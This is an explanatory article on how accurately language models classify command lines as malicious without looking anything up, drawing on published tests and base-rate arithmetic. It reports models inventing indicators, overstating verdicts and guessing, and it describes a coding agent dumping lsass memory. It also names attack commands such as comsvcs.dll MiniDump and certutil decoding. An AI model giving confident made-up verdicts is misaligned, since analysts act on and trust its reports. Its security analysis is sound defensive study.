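# Reliability of language models that judge command lines without looking anything up

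## What it means to judge a command line without looking anything up

A command line is the text that starts a program, made up of the program's name and any options and arguments. Operating systems can record that text every time a program starts, and security teams read the records for signs of an attack. Since about 2023, some of these teams have also used large language models such as GPT or Gemini, which learn from a very large body of text and produce text in reply. They paste in a command and ask what it does or whether it is malicious, often giving the model only the command. An analyst may close an alert or take a server offline based on the answer, so it matters how often the answers are wrong and whether they tend to miss attacks or flag harmless commands.

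### Processes and their records

A process is a running program. Opening the same program twice usually produces two processes. Almost every process has a parent, the process that started it. When a user double-clicks an icon on a Windows desktop, the new process's parent is normally `explorer.exe`, the Windows file manager. If a command shell's parent is a word processor, an analyst will want to know why, since working with documents rarely requires running commands.

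Windows can write an entry numbered 4688 to its security log whenever a process starts. The entry holds the time, the user account, the path of the new program and, from Windows 10 on, the name of the parent process. It also has a command-line field, but according to Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created. (Windows 10)* that field is empty until an administrator switches it on. In Microsoft's sample entry, `explorer.exe` has started `rundll32.exe`, a standard Windows program that runs code from library files. The command-line field is blank, so nobody reading the entry could tell which code ran. In *Command line process auditing*, Turner gives an example where the field is filled in and shows that `wscript.exe` ran a script. Turner also warns that the log keeps this text unencrypted and that it can include passwords, which matters for any team sending commands to an outside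 model.

Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool that now comes with Windows, records more. According to *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024), each process creation event includes the full command lines of both the process and its parent, along with a hash of the program file, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies the file. The command line is therefore one field of the event. Sysmon does not analyse the events it records, and Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* states, "No single event indicates malicious activity by itself." Rarity doesn't settle whether an event is dangerous either, because rare events can be harmless and common ones can be dangerous.

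Telemetry is a computer's records of processes, files, logins and network connections, and the team that monitors it is called a security operations center, or SOC. Automatic rules search the telemetry and raise alerts. In alert triage, an analyst decides whether to close each alert or pass it on for deeper investigation. Splunk Lantern's *Enabling Windows event log process command line logging via group policy object* notes that analysts often need the command line to tell harmless program starts from malicious ones, and that hundreds of ready-made detections use it. Some of these detections look for living off the land, in which attackers use legitimate tools already on the system, so their commands resemble ordinary administration.

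Many commands are long and obscure, and analysts want help with them. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Commands were the most common subject, making up 31% of the questions, and analysts typically asked "what does [x] do". The model had no access to the internet or to the SOC's internal systems. The analysts mostly wanted an explanation and made the decisions themselves. Singh and colleagues classified the questions but did not score the answers, so the 31% shows how often analysts wanted help with commands but not how accurate that help was.

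### Asking for a verdict

Some tools go further and have the model do the judging. Astillero (2025), in *LLM Command Scoring*, offers a small add-on for Splunk, a platform for storing and searching logs. With 192 downloads on its listing it is hardly an industry standard, but it shows the task in its barest form. An analyst writes a search that returns process records and tells the add-on which field holds the command line. The add-on sends the text of that one field, with a prepared instruction, to a model from OpenAI or Google or to one that runs on the team's own machines. Back comes a short explanation and a score:

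- 5: definitely malicious
- 4: possibly malicious
- 3: unclear
- 2: likely benign
- 1: definitely benign
- 0: not a valid command

The example search on Splunkbase's *LLM Command Scoring* page looks for processes named `lsass.exe`, the Windows component that handles logins, and keeps only commands scored 4 or 5. The search also retrieves the user account, but the model never receives it. By default, the add-on sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This makes the scores more repeatable but not more correct.

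The same page gives a sample input that starts PowerShell, the Windows command shell and scripting language, with `-nop` (skip the user's settings), `-w hidden` (show no window) and `-enc`, followed by a long run of letters and digits. The run is text in Base64, a reversible encoding, and it decodes to `http://100.100.100/malware.exe`. The address is a placeholder, one number short of a normal IP address. The decoded text contains no instruction to download or run anything, so PowerShell would stop with an error. The options alone would reasonably make a reader suspicious, and the decoded text would still look suspicious even though the command wouldn't work.

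A prompt in Splunk's *Defending at Machine-Speed* tells the model to classify a PowerShell script as "malicious" or "benign" and to output only that word, so the model can't answer that the evidence is insufficient. On Astillero's scale, a 3 can serve that purpose. Kocaer (2026), in *aitriage*, asks the model for much more about each log event, and each extra item can be wrong: a severity score from 1 to 10, a recommended action, the probability that the alert is a false positive, and indicators that the model infers by itself.

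### Closed-book and grounded verdicts

A score from Astillero's add-on is a closed-book verdict, meaning that the model uses only the supplied text and its training, with no search, database or log query. A verdict is grounded when it follows a check of records outside the model, such as the organization's software inventory, the logs of other machines, or VirusTotal, a service that collects the findings of many antivirus products. A model that receives a thousand lines of log has more information, but its verdict is still closed-book if it cannot look up anything else.

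A model learns a good deal about command lines in training. Manuals and forum posts cover the names and options of common programs, and public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK describe attackers' techniques, so a model can explain what `-enc` does and add that attackers often use it. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers to the eSentire analysts often began with an overview of the command, went through its parts and pointed out suspicious behaviour.

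Training does not, however, cover a particular company's private routines. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, and one manager recalled a model that kept flagging the nightly backups. Large encrypted transfers at night do look like data theft, and only someone with the backup schedule could tell that they were not. Turner's guide contains an unintended example of the same difficulty. To generate log entries for administrators to study, it has them run a script that creates a folder called `commandandcontrol`, copies files from a hidden folder on another machine, starts a second script and deletes the contents of a temporary directory. This classroom exercise looks like an intrusion to anyone who sees only the commands.

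File hashes are even harder to judge, because a hash reveals nothing about what the file does. The model has a basis for an answer only if the hash appeared in its training text next to a description, which is impossible for a file built after the training data ends. In *Using Gemma4 with Ollama*, Bruneau (2026) tried the small open model Gemma 4 on hashes of malware that had reached a decoy sensor within the previous 30 days, and used VirusTotal and a second lookup site, CyberGordon, for comparison. What a model has learned about the reputation of domains and addresses can also go out of date. An attacker may now control a domain that was harmless when the training data ended, and an address that once served malware may now have a legitimate owner.

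### Kinds of error

An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of an attack, such as a file hash, domain, IP address, file path or command. The crudest error is to report one that is not in the data. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) had models extract indicators from malicious scripts. The hallucinated indicators they list include `cdn.example.test`, which comes from the examples in the model's instructions, and `downprofits.ru`, a specific, believable domain with no source in the script or the prompt. An indicator missing from the visible text is not always invented, however. The address in Astillero's sample command appears only after decoding, and a model that reports it has derived it correctly.

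Misattribution means that the model identifies legitimate software as malware, or names the wrong malware family or attacker. For example, it might report a company's own remote-support program as a spying tool. A real case comes from *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on system logs. GPT-5 mini identified batch files with names like `login_keys_64bit.bat` as tools that capture passwords or keystrokes, though the dataset's makers had marked the activity as benign.

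A model can also misinterpret something that is in the input. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named `clear_logs` "the most damning evidence" of an attack, although the task was part of benign activity. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) describes a model that found a commit ID, the label a version-control system gives to a saved change in code, and reported it as the hash of a malicious file. *TIPS* (2024) describes a GPT model that explained `ForkingIgnored`, a technical code in Microsoft sign-in records, as a sign of malicious behaviour. Such errors are hard to catch automatically. A program that checks whether each reported string occurs in the input would reject `downprofits.ru` but accept all three.

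A verdict can also claim more than the evidence supports. For the sample PowerShell command, "possibly malicious" is a fair verdict, but "definitely malicious, downloads and installs malware" is not, because the decoded text contains no download. Calling a hash "malicious" without qualification when the model has never encountered it is the same error, with no evidence at all. An overstated verdict may still turn out to be right, so a single case seldom exposes the overstatement.

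All four errors can make harmless activity look like an attack. The practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study most feared the opposite error, in which the model calls a real attack benign, because they expected tired or hurried analysts to accept that verdict. One chief information security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Missed attacks are also harder to study because they often leave no output, whereas a false alarm comes with an explanation that someone can read and dispute. For that reason, Anand and colleagues closely read only the false alarms.

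### Counting the errors

In an invented example, a model judges 200 commands, 20 of them malicious, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a flag.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 27 | 173 | 200 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the model flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags, 9 of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, 18 of 27, or about 67%. The base rate is the share of all items that are malicious, 20 of 200, or 10%. If attacks were rarer, the same recall and false positive rate would give a lower precision.

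The false positive rate can differ greatly from the share of alarms that are false, though people confuse the two. Anand and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, found four of five cases of persistence, meaning the changes an attacker makes to keep access to a machine, and raised four false alarms over 8,412 log lines. Its false positive rate was 0.05%, but half of its alarms were wrong. In alert triage, the same model caught all five attacks but also flagged 18 of 21 blocks of harmless log, a false positive rate of 86%. False positive rates should be stated with their units. Comparing these two directly would mean very little, because the first is per line and the second is per block of up to 400 lines.

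Results also depend on the threshold for flagging a command. If the threshold is 4, an "unclear" rating on a real attack counts as a miss. Lowering it to 3 makes every "unclear" rating on a harmless command a false alarm. When Anand and colleagues counted "medium" suspicion as a flag along with "high", most models produced more false alarms and often caught no additional attacks.

Unlike these measures, calibration takes account of the model's stated confidence. It is the agreement between that confidence and how often the model is right. If a model attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety should be correct. A tester could make this comparison directly with the false positive probability that Kocaer's tool requests. Astillero's scale uses words instead of numbers, so a tester would first have to decide what error rate to allow for "definitely".

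## What the text of a command can and cannot settle

Some commands look the same whether an administrator or an intruder runs them. An analyst might find this one in a process log, where AssetTool stands for any inventory product:

`powershell.exe -ExecutionPolicy Bypass -File "C:\Program Files\AssetTool\inventory.ps1"`

PowerShell's execution policy controls which scripts it will run. On Windows desktops it runs none by default, and `Bypass` lifts the restriction for one session. According to Microsoft's documentation, `Bypass` suits scripts that form part of a larger application, and the policy "isn't a security system", since users can get around it by typing a script's contents at the prompt. Holmes (2008), a developer on the PowerShell team, explained that automation tools can use `Bypass` to run commands without changing a machine's permanent settings. Inventory software, which lists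 the hardware and programs on each computer, therefore has an ordinary reason to use the option, even though the word looks suspicious to anyone hunting for intruders.

An intruder with administrator rights could overwrite `inventory.ps1` with their own code, or create the whole AssetTool folder, and the command line would be identical. They could also run the genuine script, because a list of installed programs helps in planning an attack. Ordinary users can't normally write to `C:\Program Files`, so the script's location is mildly reassuring.

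To choose between the two explanations, an analyst needs records that the command does not contain:

| Record | Suggests a management tool | Suggests an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Script contents | Lists programs and reports to the company's own server | Downloads code, or sends the list to an unknown address |
| Signature | Valid, from the product's maker | Missing, though the maker signs its scripts |
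| Hash of the script | Matches the maker's release | Differs from the copy on other machines |
| Parent process | The product's own background service | A word processor, or a shell from an unexpected remote login |
| Deployment log | Shows a rollout to this machine | Has no entry |
| Frequency in the organization | Nightly, on thousands of machines | Once, on one machine |

Each of these can mislead on its own. Microsoft warns that a signed script can still be malicious. The hash in a Sysmon process creation event belongs to `powershell.exe`, which is the same file in both cases, so the analyst has to hash the script separately. As for frequency, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a rule that flags any process whose exact command line does not appear in a set of benign records. The rule generally caught more attacks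 than a similar rule based on program names and paths, but it flagged 9% of the benign processes on one dataset and 28% on another. Investigators usually combine records. The malware procedure in *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate alerts, covers the user's profile, the tree of parent and child processes, the reputation of each file hash, whether the same hash ran on other machines, and network connections.

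A closed-book model receives the same text in both cases, so it has no basis for answering differently. Suppose an intruder is behind one in a thousand runs of the inventory command. A model that always answers "benign" is wrong once in a thousand runs, but it misses every attack that takes this form. A model that always answers "malicious" catches every such attack but is wrong about the other 999 runs. In general, if a share q of the runs with identical text is malicious, no one judging by the text alone can get an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q. A more capable model may estimate q better, but it faces the same limit.

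### Commands that come close to settling it

Other commands are much less ambiguous. The memory of `lsass.exe`, the Windows login process, can hold passwords and other login secrets, and attackers often copy it to a file. One well-known method uses `rundll32.exe` to call the `MiniDump` function in the library `comsvcs.dll`. Administrators rarely need to do this, and public catalogues list it as an attack technique, so it is reasonable for a model to label the command malicious.

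Even this command identifies its target only by process number, so unless the output file has a telling name, a reader needs the process list to know that the number belongs to `lsass.exe`. The method also has innocent uses. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) describes a case at a customer of the security company Intezer in which Cursor, an AI code editor, called `MiniDump` through `comsvcs.dll`, probably while trying to debug something. Fishbein still considers this a serious risk because the resulting file can expose secrets. An alarm was useful in that case, but it would have been wrong to label the command an attack.

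How much a command's text reveals depends partly on the program it runs. In *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning*, Ongun, Tian and colleagues (2021) started from the idea that the text usually reveals the misuse of built-in Windows programs. They trained a conventional classifier, much smaller than a language model, on 1,987 expert-labelled commands, each joined to the command line of its parent. Average precision and recall were both 96%. Both reached 99% for `certutil`, which manages certificates. A command such as `certutil -decode b64file newFile.exe` looks suspicious because it turns encoded text into a program, which has little to do with certificates. Recall was only 85% for `msbuild`, which builds software from a project file. In `msbuild.exe pshell.xml`, any malicious code is inside the file, and Ongun and colleagues note that human experts sometimes couldn't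 judge such commands from the text either. Scarce training data may also explain part of the gap, since they had only 33 malicious `msbuild` examples. Attackers also write some of the text being judged, so they can add harmless-looking words to it.

### How rare attacks affect precision

About 77% of the labelled commands in Ongun and colleagues' data were malicious. In an ordinary process log almost none are, and this changes what a flag is worth. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Among N commands, πN are malicious and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

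precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If a detector with recall r = 0.99 and false positive rate f = 0.01 checks a million commands, 10 of them malicious, it flags on average 9.9 malicious commands and about 10,000 benign ones. About one flag in a thousand is therefore correct. Perfect recall would hardly help, since it would add only 0.1 correct flags on average. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

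Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. Lecture slides from UBC (2012) use similar assumptions of a million log records a day and one or two intrusions, each leaving ten records. The same arithmetic applies to language models. If Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the 80% recall and 0.05% false positive rate per line that Anand and colleagues measured on real logs, about one flag in 64 would be right on a day with one intrusion.

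Some verdicts can be reliable even when attacks are rare, because some texts are much stronger evidence than others. The odds that a command is malicious equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how many times as common its text is among malicious commands as among benign ones. In a hypothetical case where the inventory command was five times as common among malicious commands, odds of 1 to 100,000 would become 1 to 20,000, and the command would still almost certainly be harmless. If the `lsass.exe` memory dump were a million times as common, the same starting odds would become 10 to 1 in favour of an attack.

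Stamp (2022) ran into this problem in practice in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, after training small classifiers to spot the misuse of 16 Windows programs from their command lines. The classifiers averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall in testing. On a virtual machine, they flagged all 83 malicious commands, though some of these came from the training data, while Microsoft's Defender antivirus caught 8. But on live commands from numerous client machines, they produced far more false positives than expected.

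Stamp attributes the false alarms to the base rate of malicious commands but doesn't report how many there were. The test scores make this explanation plausible. If half the test data was malicious, the scores imply a false positive rate of about 0.24%. At that rate, if 10 in a million commands were malicious, only about one flag in 240 would be correct. The live commands may also have differed from the training data, which would have raised the false positive rate itself. Stamp advises against letting such a detector raise alerts directly, at least without a filter for known harmless commands, and expects human analysts to remain necessary.

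Detection rules filter activity before triage begins, but they don't necessarily raise the base rate by much. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how teams suppress false alarms, cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that compromised nothing, and in 49% a rule had correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, as the inventory script might. With r = 0.99 and f = 0.01, precision on these alerts would be about 1% if only true attacks counted as malicious, and about 97% if the attempts counted too. A precision figure for triage is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester defines "malicious".

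False alarms also cluster, which the formula doesn't show. If the inventory script runs every night on 5,000 machines, one wrong judgement produces 5,000 false alarms a night, and one exception in the filter removes them all. In an extreme case from Fishbein's review of alerts triggered by AI tools, a single detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. The detection treated `Expand.exe`, a Windows program that unpacks compressed files, as a sign of someone moving attack tools between machines, but a developer's coding agent (an AI program that can run commands itself) was setting up a shell environment. The 55% is a vendor's figure about alert labels, not an error rate for a model's closed-book verdicts, but it shows how much one misjudged routine can distort a count of false alarms.

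### What the two errors cost

Low precision does not by itself make flagging a mistake. Let p be the probability that a command is malicious, M the cost of missing an attack and A the cost of a false alarm. Leaving the command alone costs pM on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which gives a threshold:

flag when p > A / (A + M)

If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the team should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being malicious. If it does 10,000 times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and a detector is worth having even if only one in a thousand of its flags is correct. This assumes that the harm from each false alarm stays constant, which it won't at 10,000 false alarms a day, because analysts will stop reading them properly.

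*SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security incidents, similarly favours recall. Its triage score weights recall nine times more heavily than precision, on the grounds that a missed attack leaves the intruder with access while a false alarm only wastes an analyst's time. The score uses the share of benign alerts that the agent correctly dismisses in place of actual precision. That share doesn't depend on the proportion of alerts that are real attacks, so when attacks are rare, an agent can score highly even if nearly every alert it flags is benign.

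Teams can also look something up before they decide. Suppose a lookup costs L and settles the question, taking a healthy server offline costs S, and missing an attack costs M. Looking first is cheapest when p, the probability that the command is malicious, lies between L/M and 1 − L/S. With invented costs of L = 1, S = 100 and M = 10,000, that range runs from 0.01% to 99%. An unremarkable command with a one in 100,000 chance of being malicious falls below the range, so the analyst can close it without a lookup. For almost anything more suspicious, the most useful answer from a closed-book model would be that the evidence is insufficient.

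### Why models guess instead

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the habit of guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It learns to spell well because spelling follows recurring patterns, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. By the same reasoning, a model should do better on PowerShell options than on file hashes.

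Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining however small p is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses.

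*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), shows the effect by comparing two models on 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

As a remedy, they propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, a model with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)k on average by answering, which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues tried equivalent instructions on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok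 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to answer nothing. Newer models have since replaced these four. On that evidence, a security team cannot rely on stating a penalty in the prompt to stop a model from guessing.

Rewards in training appear to have more effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. This result supports the claim that incentives affect guessing, but it doesn't show that benchmark scoring caused commercial models to guess.

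The argument applies only partly to a forced verdict. Splunk's one-word prompt makes the model guess regardless of what its training rewarded, so the incentive against abstaining doesn't explain the guess or predict which word the model will choose. To maximize accuracy, a model should pick the more probable label. On the log with 10 malicious commands in a million, it could answer "benign" every time and score 99.999% but miss every attack. On a test where half the commands are malicious, it should flag any text that is even slightly more common among attacks than among benign commands. A model tuned on such a test would flag the inventory command in the illustration above, although only about one in 20,000 runs of it would be malicious in the live log.

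For questions with two possible answers, Kalai and colleagues prove only that a model's error rate cannot be lower than that of the best classifier of the same kind. They also exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt, which is the difficulty with the inventory script. Credit for "I don't know" would encourage a model to give that answer when the prompt doesn't contain enough information, but somebody would still have to fetch the records. Even if the model has tools to fetch them, the usual scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

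This argument applies most directly where the model can leave something out. In a written explanation, for instance, the model doesn't have to name a malware family or a domain, but if its training rewarded always giving an answer, it is likely to name one anyway.

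## Tests on single commands and scripts with known labels

A tester can measure how often closed-book verdicts are wrong by giving a model commands or scripts with known labels and counting its mistakes. Published results vary widely. In one test, 15 of the 36 process events that a model flagged were harmless. In another, two models accepted all 496 harmless commands. Much of the difference comes from how the testers chose the commands, what they told the model and what they counted as a mistake.

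### An early test on an infected machine

In February 2023, researchers at the security company Kaspersky tested text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Securelist's *IoC detection experiments with ChatGPT* reports that the model gave promising answers to initial questions about well-known attack tools such as Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from memory. It did badly on hashes, failing to recognize a well-known hash of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. It labeled domains of the criminal group FIN7 as malicious, but only on the grounds that the names seemed designed to pass for legitimate ones.

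The researchers then built a scanner that collected six kinds of records from a Windows machine, put each record into a short question and kept the records where the model's answer contained "yes". For a newly installed service, they gave the model the service's name and launch command, asked whether these were "an indicator of compromise", and added "Think about it step by step." For PowerShell code, they also asked about obfuscation, which means disguising code to make it hard to read. The model could not look anything up. Before the scan, the researchers infected the machine with Meterpreter and PowerShell Empire, two remote-control tools common in attack exercises, and acted out some typical attacker procedures.

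| Records | Total | Flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | 137 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Service installations | 12 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| Process creation, Windows security log | 1,033 | 36 | 15 | 58% |
| Process creation, Sysmon | 474 | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| PowerShell script blocks | 509 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Programs set to start automatically | 1,412 | 4 | 1 | 75% |

The precision column is calculated from Securelist's counts. The three perfect scores are based on only ten flags in total. The two process-creation rows are more informative, but their results differ even though both logs record programs starting. If the model missed few attacks, its false positive rate was about 1.5% on the security log and 0.2% on Sysmon. Securelist doesn't explain the difference. It may mean little, since one routine command that ran fifteen times could produce fifteen false alarms.

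At least 2% of the events in the security log were malicious. On an ordinary machine, where attacks are much rarer, the same error rates would give far lower precision.

Securelist doesn't say how many attacks the model missed, so recall can't be calculated from these figures. The one miss it describes was a dump of the SAM, the Windows database that holds the password hashes of local accounts. The model caught a similar theft from the memory of `lsass.exe`, where the command named both the target and a dump file. But in another answer it described `lsass.exe` itself as a possible sign of malware, although the process runs on every Windows machine. SAM dumping and `lsass.exe` are both well documented, so these two errors seem to come more from gaps in the model's knowledge than from a lack of local context.

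Some of the correct flags had weak reasons. In one case, the model's explanation was that `-ep bypass`, a short form of the execution-policy option in the inventory command above, "tells PowerShell to bypass security checks". By that reasoning it would flag the inventory script every night. A freshly installed machine has no such software, so the weakness would not cause false positives there. Securelist notes that its test machine was fresh and warns that a production system would probably generate more false positives.

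Staged attacks can also be too easy to recognize. Nikitchuk (2025), in *Advancing Cyber Threat Detection Through Host-Based Security Log Analysis*, simulated 1,064 attack techniques with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of attack scripts. ChatGPT recognized traces of the collection in the logs and suggested that a security test was probably under way. Some entries contained the technique's catalogue number. Before the main tests with GPT-4o, Nikitchuk therefore replaced the names of the collection and its tools. A model can use such traces, which real intruders don't leave, to label a command correctly without judging the command itself.

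### Converting precision into a false positive rate

Splunk tested its prompt, which allows only the one-word answers "malicious" and "benign", on three small open-weight models from 2024. It removed duplicates from script collections that earlier researchers had assembled, then gave all three models the same random sample of 2,000 PowerShell scripts, half malicious and half benign. Splunk reports precision and recall but not the false positive rate, which a team needs to predict what would happen on its own data.

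The rate can be worked out from the other two. In the precision formula, a balanced sample has π = 0.5, so π and 1 − π cancel:

precision = r / (r + f)

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

f = r × (1 − precision) / precision

For Llama 3, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1.00, f is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Implied false positive rate | No usable answer |
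|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 100% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 70% | 100% | 43% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 79% | 99.5% | 26% | 5.7% |

These rates also reproduce the accuracies that Splunk reports (87%, 78% and 86%) to within a percentage point. Splunk's scores exclude scripts for which the model gave no usable answer, about 114 for Mistral. In a SOC, someone would still have to deal with those scripts.

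The best of the three models flagged one harmless script in four, although Splunk describes the precision as high, with "few false positives". To show the benefit, Splunk imagines a queue of 1,000 PowerShell alerts, which would take an analyst 83 hours at five minutes each. If 10 of them were malicious, Llama 3 at these rates would flag all 10 along with about 250 harmless ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be right, but the analyst could set aside about 740 alerts and finish the rest in under 22 hours.

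That is a substantial saving if the near-perfect recall holds up, which is uncertain. Malicious scripts from published collections may have been in the models' training text. The benign scripts in a real queue would also be harder to classify, since Splunk's proposed workflow sends the model only scripts that a hunting query has already scored as suspicious. Rewritten attacks may be harder to catch. Cisco found that a security-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was 4.7% more accurate than the original on standard PowerShell scripts but missed some rewritten versions that did the same thing.

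Some apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. In *PowerShellm ou la détection PowerShell via LLM*, Grelot, Fons and Hoarau (2024) adapted a language model to detect malicious PowerShell and found errors in its training data by questioning it. Wrong labels could explain part of Llama 3's 25%, but they would have to be extremely common to explain most of it.

Splunk's models could read each script's code, so their results don't apply to commands that only name a file to run, like the inventory command. Splunk later tried to improve on this baseline, partly by including worked examples in the prompt.

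### When the prompt contains the rules

The most favourable results come from a 2026 benchmark for aegish, a prototype Linux shell that sends each command to a language model before running it. The model answers "allow", "warn" or "block". The developers tested nine models on 676 harmful commands and 496 harmless ones, without asking them to reason step by step. A harmful command counted as detected only if the model blocked it, while a harmless one counted as accepted if the model allowed it or warned about it.

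| Model | Harmful commands blocked | Harmful, only warned | Harmful, allowed | Harmless commands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 12 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Llama Primus | 96.4% | 4 | 17 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 95.9% | 15 | 13 | 98.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.7% | 13 | 16 | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 11 | 8 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 18 | 32 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 28 | 2 | 100% |
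| GPT-5 Nano | 88.3% | 25 | 50 | 98.6% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 78.6% | 128 | 17 | 100% |

(The two middle columns are counts. Content filters, badly formatted answers and timeouts account for the remaining misses.)

Four models passed the developers' target of 95% detection, and none blocked more than 3.2% of the harmless commands. That is far below the 25% to 43% in Splunk's test, but the task was much easier. The models are also newer and mostly stronger, which presumably helps.

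The prompt contained 13 written rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that matched a command determined the answer. For example, a command that reads the password hash file should be blocked, and a plain download should get a warning. The models therefore had to match each command to a policy, not decide what an attacker would do, and "harmful" meant forbidden by that policy. Many of the forbidden actions, such as opening a second shell from inside a text editor, are ordinary work on most Linux machines. They are a problem for aegish because it can't monitor what happens in the second shell.

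The developers also chose harmful commands that a reader can judge from the text. They took them from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard Unix programs, and left out four of its twelve categories because the answer there depends on file permissions or other settings that the command doesn't show. This is sensible for comparing models, but it excludes commands that a model can't judge without more information. The models may also have seen many of the catalogue's examples in training, since it is public.

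A few commands that cannot be judged from their text alone remained in the test. Afterwards, the developers found seven package installations that were labelled harmful although no rule in the prompt covered them. One was `dpkg -i x_1.0_all.deb`, which installs a software package from a file. A package can carry scripts that run during installation, so the danger depends on the file's contents, as with the inventory script. None of the nine models blocked this command. Relabelling all seven would change a model's detection rate by at most about one percentage point.

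The harmless set was even easier. The developers started with 840 commands from a public dataset and removed any that were dangerous, incomplete or in conflict with the blocking rules, which left 290. They then added 206 commands written by a language model. Most of the resulting commands are like `ls ~/Documents`, which lists a folder. Only 4.2% contain a security-related term, and the developers consider the set too easy to reveal differences between the models.

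Commands that a model writes on request tend to be textbook examples. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a framework that intentionally generates such examples as training data. One prompt asks for a "standard, legitimate command" that builds software with `msbuild`, and a critic then checks that the result is an ordinary build command. These examples can teach a classifier what normal use looks like, but testing on them shows little about how a model handles the odd but legitimate commands that cause false alarms in practice.

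Even on this set, some models blocked familiar software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked `nautilus`, a Linux file manager, because it can open terminal sessions. GPT-5 Mini, with a stated confidence of 0.95, blocked `pip3 install requests`, which installs a very common Python library, because installers download and run outside code. Both reasons are true, and a strict reading of the rules might support them. About 61% of the wrongly blocked commands started graphical programs and about 25% involved developer tools or package managers, so a short list of approved programs would remove many of these errors.

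Another problem with counting warnings as acceptance is that the acceptance rate doesn't show how many warnings the model gives. Under the rules, the model should warn about plain downloads and commands that list processes, both of which administrators run all the time. In aegish, the user reads the warning and confirms, which takes a few seconds. In a SOC, each warning could become an alert for an analyst. The ranking also depends on how warnings are counted. If a warning on a harmful command counted as a detection, Foundation-Sec-8B would rise from 78.6% to 97.5%, and from last place to fourth.

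For the same reason, Claude Haiku 4.5's higher score than Claude Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that smaller models judge commands better. Of Opus's 54 misses, 28 were warnings and 21 were empty replies caused by Anthropic's content filter. Opus allowed only two harmful commands outright, as few as any model in the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

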